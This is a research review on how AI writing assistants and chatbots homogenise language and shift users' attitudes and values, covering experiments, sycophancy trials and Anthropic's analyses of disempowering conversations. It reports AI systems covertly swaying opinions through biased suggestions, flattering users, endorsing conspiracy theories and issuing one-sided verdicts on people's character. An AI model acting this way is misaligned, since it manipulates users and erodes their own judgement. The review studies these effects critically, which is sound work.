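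The losses included cultural detail. One Indian participant working alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, working with suggestions, wrote more generically about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

Other results showed the opposite effect or almost no change. Indian writers used a wider range of words with AI, reaching the American level, so each essay became more varied even though the essays became more like one another. Almost the same share of Indian participants chose Christmas as their favourite festival without AI (three of 24) as with it (five of 36). Sushi appeared in no essays without AI and in three with it, too few to show a change in taste.

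On average, accepted suggestions from GPT-4o made up about half of each AI-assisted Indian essay and 42 per cent of each American one. Part of the increase in similarity therefore comes from comparing GPT-4o's text with other GPT-4o text. That is still a change in what people send and publish, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether participants wrote differently once the suggestions stopped.

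### When people keep their own ideas

A follow-up preprint, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), suggests that the timing of the AI's help matters a lot. Dong and Yakura asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors. Some worked alone, some received metaphors from an AI, and some invented their own before an AI helped to explain them. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others, so a higher number means less variety.

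| Writers | No AI | AI supplies the metaphor | AI explains the writer's metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Variety fell clearly when the AI supplied the ideas, but when people supplied them, the difference from working alone was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.52). Dong and Yakura cite two other studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which people also kept more original ideas if they thought for themselves before using a language model.

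AI polishing still made people's wording more alike, though their ideas stayed varied. When the researchers measured the metaphors together with their explanations, the polished texts were more similar to one another than the texts people wrote alone.

Non-native speakers contributed more variety than native speakers when both worked alone. With AI ideas, that difference was no longer detectable, but the test of whether AI had reduced it was not significant (p = 0.28). This evidence is too weak to conclude that AI erased the extra variety from non-native speakers.

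The researchers also had three language models play the participants, using each person's real background. Every simulated group produced less varied metaphors than every human group, including the people who had used AI ideas. This is a reason to be cautious about the lock-in simulation by Qiu and colleagues, in which one language model played all 100 people.

In all of these experiments, a person was in charge of the task. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely varied where a person contributes when an AI does most of the work. The results may not carry over to writing done mostly by AI, which is likely to become more common as people hand whole tasks to agents.

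### Why none of this shows a change in values

A person who starts saying "delve" instead of "explore" hasn't necessarily changed what they care about. When an Indian employee accepts the suggested phrase "finds you well" in an email to her boss, the email sounds more American, but her sense of what she owes her employer may not have changed.

Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a short questionnaire about values after the writing tasks. Indians and Americans differed on eight of its ten values, which the researchers used to confirm that the two groups were culturally different. They didn't compare the answers of people who had used AI with those of people who hadn't. The narrowing of topics in the WildChat records doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns what people asked about rather than what they valued.

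Yakura and colleagues ask whether more important associations and habits of thought could spread the way words do. The word experiment is weak evidence that they could. Its designers deliberately chose word pairs that differed little in tone or formality, so participants gave up nothing by switching. People may resist far more when a suggestion conflicts with something they care about. Testing that requires measuring people's values before and after they use an assistant.

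### Does altered language change later models?

Yakura and colleagues think that people's altered language may change later models, because people who have picked up a model's habits no longer produce writing that is independent of it. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the change in speech and didn't test it by comparing a model trained on altered language with one trained on unaltered language.

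Successive GPT models' use of "delve" suggests that other forces can easily outweigh the effect of training on newer text. When GPT-3.5-turbo edited research abstracts, it raised the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by a factor of about 380. The factor was 100 for GPT-4-turbo and 40 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 used the word slightly less than the human authors had. If the later models learned from newer text, in which "delve" was more common, they should have used it more.

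Yakura and colleagues believe that OpenAI was reacting to the word's reputation. This would also be a feedback loop, but a negative one that runs through public complaints and a company's decisions instead of through training text. The evidence is mostly timing, and it doesn't fit closely, because GPT-4-turbo's preference for the word was already weaker in April 2024, before the word's use in podcasts peaked.

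A rough calculation suggests how much of a model's preference for a word people adopt. GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by 380, and speakers on science and technology podcasts multiplied their use of it by 1.44. On a logarithmic scale, the speakers adopted about 6 per cent of the model's excess. For the loop gain to exceed 1, the next model would have to amplify the excess in human language about sixteenfold on that scale. The two figures come from different kinds of language, which limits the comparison. The gain could also be higher for heavy users, since many of the speakers may never have used ChatGPT.

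Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call the full loop unstudied. A developer could test it by training two small models on equal amounts of new writing, one on text from people who had used an assistant for months and the other on text from similar people who hadn't. Everyone would have to write without AI help, because otherwise the experiment would mostly measure the effect of pasted AI text. If the first model showed more of the assistant's habits than the second, people would have carried those habits from one model to the next.

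## Experiments on whether AI conversations change values

Most experiments on AI influence measure responses to a single issue or situation, so they study attitudes rather than values. An exception is *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026), in which Rahman, Sadek and Desai gave 200 American adults a values questionnaire before a brief encounter with AI, straight after it, and again one task later.

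### A circle of values

The questionnaire comes from the work of Shalom Schwartz, who arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. He sorts most of them into four groups:

- openness to change, such as independence and new experiences
- self-enhancement, such as achievement and power
- conservation, such as security and tradition
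- self-transcendence, such as concern for other people and for nature

Openness to change and self-enhancement are adjacent on Schwartz's circle of values. He says both have a personal focus because they concern a person's own interests, while conservation and self-transcendence have a social focus because they concern relations with other people.

The PVQ-RR, the revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, has 57 short portraits of people, three for each value. One portrait might describe someone who thinks it is important to be successful. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

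The researchers split the questionnaire into three parallel forms of 19 questions, with one question for each value, and gave every participant a different form each time, because people who answered the same questions three times in half an hour would remember their earlier answers. In a pilot study, 100 people answered all 57 questions, and scores from each form correlated closely with scores from the full questionnaire (0.88 to 0.97). But average scores for openness to change and self-enhancement differed between forms by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect the researchers later found. This shouldn't distort the result, because they used the same mix of form orders in every group and adjusted for the remaining differences.

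### From ratings to a score

Some people give high ratings to everything, but someone who answers 5 to every question has the same priorities as someone who always answers 3. The researchers therefore centre the scores by subtracting each person's average over all 19 answers. If a woman's overall average is 4.2 and her self-enhancement answers average 3.4, her centred score for self-enhancement is −0.8.

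They then combine the four centred scores into one:

personal focus = (4OC + 3SE)/7 − (5CO + 5ST)/10

The letters stand for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, and each multiplier is the number of questions about that group on a form. The other two questions, on humility and on protecting one's public image, count only towards the overall average. A positive score means a person puts their own interests ahead of their ties to others, and zero means an even balance.

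Suppose the woman's centred scores before a conversation are 0.3, −0.8, −0.1 and 0.4, in the order of the letters above. Her personal focus is

(1.2 − 2.4)/7 − (−0.5 + 2)/10 = −0.32

Afterwards her scores are 0.3, −0.3, −0.2 and 0.25, which gives

(1.2 − 0.9)/7 − (−1 + 1.25)/10 = 0.02

She has moved 0.34 points, from a lean towards social focus to an almost even balance.

Her self-transcendence score fell from 0.4 to 0.25, but she may not care any less about other people. If she raises her three self-enhancement answers by one point each and changes nothing else, her overall average rises by 3/19, or about 0.16, and every other centred score falls by the same amount. The personal-focus score doesn't have this problem, because subtracting social focus from personal focus cancels out the overall average.

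Thinking about a dilemma or answering questions about values a second time could also raise the score. To account for this, the researchers subtracted the change in a control group from the change in each AI group, as in the earlier comparison between a nurse and similar nurses who didn't use an assistant.

### A neutral chat and a temporary shift

Participants read three real dilemmas posted on Reddit, each setting someone's own interests against other people's. In one, a 23-year-old has signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away, although he pays half his family's rent and does most of the caring for a sibling with a learning disability. After each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in one version of the questionnaire.

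AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason, and not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The control group of 50 read a fixed text, also written by AI, that restated the dilemma's considerations. The experiment therefore measures what a conversation adds to reading AI text, but not any effect of the reading itself.

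Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points after a chat with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary, these effects ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 (d). A person who raised all three self-enhancement answers by one point and left the rest unchanged would score 3/7 of a point (0.43) higher, which is about the size of the ChatGPT effect. That effect is also within the range found in earlier experiments designed to change people's values.

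Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift. Participants' uncentred ratings of self-transcendence barely changed, so they gave more importance to achievement and power without reporting a similar drop in concern for others. The nurse who wanted to be a ward manager may have changed in this way.

After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The shift had faded, but somewhat less than these small differences imply. Between the second and third questionnaires, the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 while the control group's rose by 0.11, so roughly a third of the fading came from the control group catching up. Compared with their own starting points, the chat groups still showed about 60 per cent of their original movement around the circle. Giving advice on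 several such dilemmas may gradually make everyone's answers more personal, and a conversation may make that change happen sooner.

The groups were also too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. With 50 people in each, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more between two AI models. The final comparison with the control group had roughly the same limit, so it could easily have missed a remaining shift of half that size.

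The cause of the shift is less clear. People in the chat groups spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, so they had more time to think. Nobody in the experiment talked a dilemma over with another person. A friend who asked good questions might have had the same effect, in which case the shift would be due to conversation in general rather than to AI.

The researchers suspect that the models' biases contributed, because earlier studies found that commercial models' outputs tend to reflect values common in Western, individualistic societies. All three models moved people in the same direction, which weakens the case for relying on several assistants to prevent lock-in.

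Participants' values shifted in the same direction, but neither their priorities nor their advice became detectably more alike. Their advice reused words and ideas from their own chats, but the amount they reused didn't explain how far their values shifted. This is one of the few direct checks on whether borrowed language accompanies changed values.

### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a persuasive chatbot on 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight scenarios, such as one in which a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. They rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to the chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the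 case and tried to change the participant's judgement. For the other four, it talked about a harmless topic such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
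| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

On these averages, a five-minute conversation seems to have changed people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. The effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved had disappeared by the follow-up, except in the scenarios where the chatbot had argued for a stricter view. Despite the paper's title, the experiment can't show that anyone's values changed, because a judgement about one manager is an attitude rather than a value.

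The follow-up also reused the eight scenarios, so participants may have remembered their last answer or an argument they had found convincing. Rahman, Sadek and Desai used a new dilemma each time, which is a harder test of whether an influence carries over. This may partly explain why the effect lasted two weeks in one study and faded within a single task in the other.

### Ratings that drift back by themselves

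The chatbot tried to lower participants' first ratings if they were above 5 and raise them if they were below 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more typical one.

A student's opinion of the manager might vary from day to day around 6.5. If he is annoyed with his own boss on the day of the experiment, he might answer 8, and the chatbot would then argue for leniency. Two weeks later he would probably give a lower rating even if he had spent the five minutes talking about cats. Someone who first gave an unusually low rating would tend to drift upwards. Both ratings would move in the direction the chatbot was pushing. Comparing them with the average change after neutral chats doesn't correct for this, because there the high ratings that fall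 and the low ratings that rise cancel out.

Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplement by splitting the neutral-chat scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Immediately after the chats, ratings had changed significantly more in the persuasion scenarios than in the matching neutral ones, both towards leniency (p = 0.045) and towards strictness (p = 0.008). This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot changed people's judgements that day.

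The evidence that the change lasted is weaker. The researchers compared ratings given just after the chat with ratings at the two-week follow-up. Judgements that the chatbot had made more lenient stayed about the same, while high ratings in the neutral scenarios fell (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean predicts. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion persisted, but if the neutral ratings fell towards the persuaded ones, the difference between them shrank.

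For example, suppose both sets of ratings start at 7.5. Straight after the chats, the persuaded ratings are 7.0 and the neutral ones are still 7.5, so the chatbot's effect is 0.5. Two weeks later, the persuaded ratings are still 7.0, but the neutral ones have drifted down to 7.2. The chatbot's effect has shrunk to 0.2, even though the persuaded ratings never rebounded. To find out how much of the effect remained, the researchers would need to compare the change from first rating to follow-up in the two sets of scenarios, which they don't report. A better design would have chosen the chatbot's direction at random for everyone.

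The paper also gives two different effect sizes for the push towards strictness after two weeks, d = 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. Both are probably wrong, because with 26 people an effect that large would produce a far smaller p-value than the reported 0.008. The published p-values make sense if the figures in the main text are really the standard deviations of the changes. Dividing the average changes by those figures gives d = 0.79 straight after the chat and 0.65 two weeks later. The equivalent values for leniency, in the full sample, are 0.61 and 0.64. These effects are still substantial, but they don't support the abstract's claim that the influence grew stronger over time.

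### Biased suggestions and ordinary summaries

People can also pick up an AI's slant while using it for something else. In March 2026 *Science Advances* published an experiment on writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. One of the researchers, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, points out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that such tools are already in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

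UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes an experiment in which about 2,500 people wrote about contested issues while an assistant offered suggestions that the researchers had deliberately biased. The assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position whichever way it leaned. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, this happened even to people who didn't use any of the suggested text. The suggestions also had more influence when they appeared live than when people read similar ones as fixed text. In the American experiment, chatting also moved people's values more than reading did, so interaction may add to the influence of the words themselves.

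In the mildest case, no one had instructed the AI to take a side. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of two historical events: the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which were all factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

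The average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading GPT-4o's default summaries (d = 0.14), a difference equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step along the scale. The average was 3.67 when the researchers told GPT-4o to frame events in a liberal way and 3.36 when they told it to frame them in a conservative way.

The default result is fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant difference from Wikipedia in any group, and a further analysis moderately supported the absence of an effect. Wikipedia's accounts may also be slanted, so the comparison can't show which source was closer to neutral. Still, it is a useful example of how emphasis can influence readers.

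### Whether people notice

The *Science Advances* experiment has the most direct evidence on whether people notice the influence. Most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed, according to Scientific American. Mor Naaman of Cornell, another of the researchers, calls it "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

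Warnings didn't help. Attitudes shifted both among participants told before the task that the AI would be biased and among those told afterwards that it had been. One likely reason is that a warning doesn't tell people how far their views have moved. To correct for the bias, they would need to know what they would have thought without the assistant, which neither they nor researchers can observe. A company that discloses its assistant's slant may therefore satisfy a demand for honesty without protecting users from the slant.

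Other experiments offer only indirect evidence. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, participants rated their AI model on seven measures, including likeability, trust and the quality of its answers. Together, the ratings explained 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far participants' values shifted, which was not statistically significant. An auditor couldn't have used them to identify the people most influenced.

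Teng and colleagues found that participants rated the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and concluded that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratings, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. The researchers never asked participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

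### Why persistence decides the matter

Karell, the senior researcher on the history experiment, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the effects are modest but "could compound" with frequent use. Whether they do depends on how much of each shift lasts until the next use.

Suppose every use adds a shift of 0.4 points, about the size of the effect in the American experiment, and that a fixed share of the accumulated shift remains when the person next uses the assistant. After many uses the total settles at

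total shift = shift per use / (1 − share retained)

| Share retained between uses | After 1 use | After 10 uses | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 50 per cent | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 90 per cent | 0.4 | 2.6 | 4 |

If users retain 10 per cent of the shift in their values from one conversation to the next, a thousand conversations change those values little more than one does. If they retain 90 per cent, the total shift is ten times the first, even if the assistant learns nothing from users.

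The simple model must become inaccurate well before the predicted shift reaches 4 points. Scores on the personal-focus measure can't go above 5, and 4 points is nearly five standard deviations. To move that far from a typical starting point, a person would have to rate almost every portrait about personal interests near the top of the scale and almost every one about other people near the bottom. The hundredth conversation would probably move someone less than the first, because they would already have heard most of what the assistant could say. Friends, work and family would also pull them back. The calculation can help show when small effects are worth worrying about, but it can't predict anyone's values.

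The share retained also depends on how often someone uses the assistant. Suppose each question causes a shift of 0.4, which fades by half every three hours. If someone asks one question a day, less than 1 per cent of the shift is left by the next day, and the total stays at about 0.4. If someone asks a question every hour, 79 per cent is left each time, and the total rises towards 1.9. An average over all users could therefore hide a large effect on the heaviest users.

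There is little evidence so far on how long these shifts last. After a neutral chat, the shift in values was close to zero one task later, but the experiment was too small to distinguish 10 per cent retention from 40 per cent. Teng and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of some deliberate persuasion may last two weeks, though the doubts already described apply. The conspiracy-theory dialogues changed beliefs for two months. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites a 30-minute exercise from 2014 that was designed to make people care more about others and still had a detectable effect on their values four weeks later.

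A temporary shift in values can have lasting consequences even if it never becomes value drift. For example, a young man may decide only once whether to leave his family. If he talks to an assistant just before deciding, a shift that lasts ten minutes could affect his choice. People who consult an assistant before every important decision could make many choices under its influence and still give the same answers as before on a questionnaire a month later.

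### Three weeks of agreeable advice

The best evidence on repeated use comes from a trial of sycophantic AI. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the fourth had no assigned AI. The conversations were about questionable choices the user was considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical agreement could do harm.

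Each week the researchers asked participants how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family, but they didn't measure participants' values. People still favoured friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). They didn't spend less time with other people, and the researchers detected no effect on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong.

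These results bear on how much of a conversation's effect carries over to the next. If each conversation added the same amount and 90 per cent of the effect carried over, the difference between the groups would roughly double between the end of the first week and the end of the third. Ibrahim and colleagues instead describe a shift in advice-seeking that emerged early and persisted, which fits a lower rate of retention better. However, participants felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks. The researchers deleted its chat history after every conversation, so the AI couldn't have been getting to know them, and the change must have been in the participants.

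The final survey came when the conversations ended, so the trial can't show whether any of the effects lasted after participants stopped using the model. The trial also used a model from November 2024, and newer assistants may behave differently.

In a separate study, another 500 participants had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice had been the most useful.

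This makes repeated exposure more likely, because people tend to go back to an assistant they like. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the sycophantic version's advice focused more on the self and less on other people than the advice from the other two, which connects the trial to the experiment on values. An obvious next step is to test whether months of such advice also make people's values more self-focused.

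### What a year-long trial would need

A trial of value drift would have to follow people for much longer and use a proper values questionnaire. It could give participants all 57 questions of the PVQ-RR at the start, every few months, and at the end. They should answer on days when they haven't just been talking to an assistant, or the scores would mix lasting changes with temporary ones. The most important measurement would come a month or more after participants stopped using the assigned assistant. Without it, a short-lived effect that each conversation renews would look the same as value drift.

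A comparison group would be hard to find, because few people would agree to avoid AI for a year and those who did might be unusual. It would be easier to assign everyone an assistant and vary one feature at random, such as how often it mentions pay or family when someone asks about a job. A group that talked to trained human advisers would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of conversation. Researchers would also need to keep the models fixed or record every update, since developers now change their assistants several times a year.

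The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. By a standard formula, an 80 per cent chance of detecting d = 0.2 requires about 390 people in each group, and d = 0.1 requires nearly 1,600. Adjusting for people's starting scores would reduce these numbers, while studying heavy users or different countries separately would increase them.

Participants could report what they did as well as what they valued. If an assistant really made people more ambitious, some of them should work longer hours, apply for different jobs or volunteer less. The researchers could check some of these reports against payslips or calendars.

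Keeping people in the trial may be the hardest part. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7 per cent of those assigned an AI did not complete all 12 sessions, even with a bonus for finishing. If people dropped out at that rate every three weeks, only about one in twenty would be left after a year. Dropout usually slows, but those who stay are likely to be the ones who enjoy the assistant most. If one version of the assistant drives more people away than another, the groups will no longer be comparable. The researchers would therefore need to keep sending the questionnaire to people who had stopped using the assistant.

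## Looking for drift in conversation records and surveys

A year-long trial of value drift would be slow and expensive, but two large bodies of evidence already exist. AI companies hold records of what people type to their assistants, and survey organisations have asked people about their values for decades. The records cover far more real decisions than any experiment could, but they rarely include a measure of the user's values. The surveys measure values, but most began before people used AI, so their early rounds have no data on AI use.

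### What counts as disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions go against those values.

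Anthropic illustrates this with someone deciding whether to quit a job. If Claude gives her a false idea of how well she suits other roles, it distorts her beliefs. If she starts to put titles and pay above the creative fulfilment she really cares about, her value judgement has become distorted. And if she sends a cover letter Claude wrote that leaves out what motivates her, her action no longer fits her values.

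A transcript rarely shows what someone originally valued, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that make one of these outcomes more likely. For value judgements, the main sign is a user handing moral questions to the assistant. Regularly asking Claude "tell me if I'm a good person" counts as moderate, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance counts as severe.

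This scale measures how much people delegate, not how much they change. A man who keeps asking whether his brother behaved badly, and keeps getting answers that match what he already thought, can score as high as someone whose priorities changed completely because of the answers. The nurse who grew more ambitious would probably score low, because she asked about a job rather than about right and wrong, and a steady emphasis on pay would be hard to detect in any one conversation.

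### Classifying conversations without reading them

The researchers used Clio, a tool that analyses conversations with language models so that staff don't have to read them. The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of the original 1,499,397.
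2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the kinds of potential, and four covered conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.
3. Opus wrote short descriptions of how Claude and the user had behaved.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group using illustrative phrases instead of long quotations.

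Privacy restrictions also kept the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next. This seriously limits any search for value drift.

Other research suggests that a developer can follow users without reading their conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes automated classification of more than 3 million conversations, with no human review. The researchers also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They studied emotional well-being, but a company could study values in a similar way if users agreed to answer a questionnaire.

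### How reliable the ratings are

To check the classifier, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The conversations came from users who had pressed Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the full text with Anthropic. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because, on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

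Severe cases are so rare that even a few mistakes could distort the count. Of every 100,000 conversations in the main sample, about 7,350 passed the first screening, and Opus rated about 76 as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 100 of the conversations that passed, mistakes would account for nearly all of the 76. A check of 50 conversations is too small to rule out an error rate that low.

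The screening stage probably made the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, it discarded 11.7 per cent of those the full classifier judged to have moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates, and the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

### How often it happens

Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

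| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. (The figure for relationships is nearer 9.5 per cent in a chart in Anthropic's summary.) Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations and had a rate below 1 per cent. At the 8 per cent rate, someone who had 50 conversations about relationships in a year would have about four with such potential.

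In the conversations that could distort value judgements, Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely objected to them. Anthropic concludes that people are giving up their judgement voluntarily rather than being manipulated. But the influence may still be unacceptable when users ask for it, because someone can ask a sincere question and get a confident answer based on one side of a quarrel.

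The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had turned into actual harm. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, including some with people who had ended relationships over conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed. They found signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600, including some in which users sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me".

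The researchers detected no distorted value judgements in the main sample, but their method would probably miss them. It counts a case only if the user recognises the harm and mentions it in the same conversation, and people who judge a change by their new values may not regret it. The researchers also had no confirmed example to test this part of the classifier on. The study therefore provides almost no evidence for or against value drift.

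### A rise over time, and higher ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The same classifier assessed every month's conversations, so a change in how conversations were assessed can't explain the rise. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

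The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up gradually over several months. The mix of people rating conversations, or their reasons for rating them, may also have changed. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and several hundred are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model eliminates 300 of those complaints, the potentially disempowering share rises from 3 per cent to 4.3 per cent, although the number of such conversations is still 30.

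Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of harm. They rated conversations well below average when there were signs of actual harm to their actions or value judgements, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

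If Anthropic trained Claude directly on these ratings, the feedback loop could reward it for taking over people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best. This selection hardly changed the share of disempowering answers, so this reward model neither amplified the problem, as raw user ratings might, nor corrected it.

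Anthropic was studying its own product, and its models wrote the answers and graded them. Two of the four researchers work elsewhere, and the findings on user ratings aren't flattering to the company. But outsiders can't check the results without access to the transcripts. The researchers published their classification prompts, so other developers could run the same analysis on their own assistants.

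### The model's values and the user's values

What an assistant expresses is easier to record than what its users value. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 Claude conversations from February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A model then listed every value Claude expressed, meaning any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide an answer. This produced 3,307 distinct values. "Helpfulness" and "professionalism" each appeared in nearly a quarter of the conversations, while others, such as "filial piety", were rare. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values matched the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time.

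Claude often expressed the same value as the user. In a second sample, it did so in 20.1 per cent of the conversations in which the user expressed a value and Claude supported it, 15.3 per cent of those in which it reframed the user's values, and 1.2 per cent of those in which it strongly resisted them. Part of this pattern follows from the categories, since an answer that opposes a value is unlikely to express it too. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. They also didn't record who expressed a value first, so in some cases the user may have been repeating Claude.

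The list of users' values is much less complete. To protect privacy, the researchers counted only values that people stated explicitly, and more than half of the conversations contained none. Many of the values they counted may be weak evidence of what the user cares about. "Authenticity" was the most common, and it appeared most often when people were writing marketing material, fiction or job applications. Someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic may not care much about authenticity elsewhere.

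The values Claude expresses are therefore best treated as a measure of what users were exposed to. When people asked about relationships, Claude was especially likely to bring up "healthy boundaries". One woman might take this advice and see less of her mother, while another might find it cold and ring her mother that evening. Both transcripts could end with Claude's answer, so the difference wouldn't be recorded. To find out how the advice affected them, a researcher would have to give both women a values questionnaire such as the PVQ-RR, then repeat it months later.

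### Linking surveys to AI use

The World Values Survey has interviewed people in dozens of countries roughly every five years since 1981, asking about subjects such as family, work, religion and trust. Researchers could link its results to AI use by adding questions about how often people use an assistant and for what, or by comparing countries where assistants spread early with those where they spread late. Self-reported use is imprecise, so it would help if some participants also agreed to share their usage records.

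A simple correlation between AI use and values would still be misleading, because ambitious people may be more likely to take up AI. Suppose a 2026 survey finds that users rate achievement at 3.7 out of 6 and non-users rate it at 3.2. If the same people had answered in 2021, the future users might already have scored 3.4 and the others 3.0. In that case, 0.4 of the 0.5 gap existed before the users took up AI. Both groups became more ambitious, and users' scores rose by only 0.1 more than non-users' did. Even that difference could come from something else, such as users being younger and changing faster.

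According to a summary of Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the researchers ran a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of interacting with a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. The assigned conditions had no overall effect on well-being, but people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up worse off. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot.

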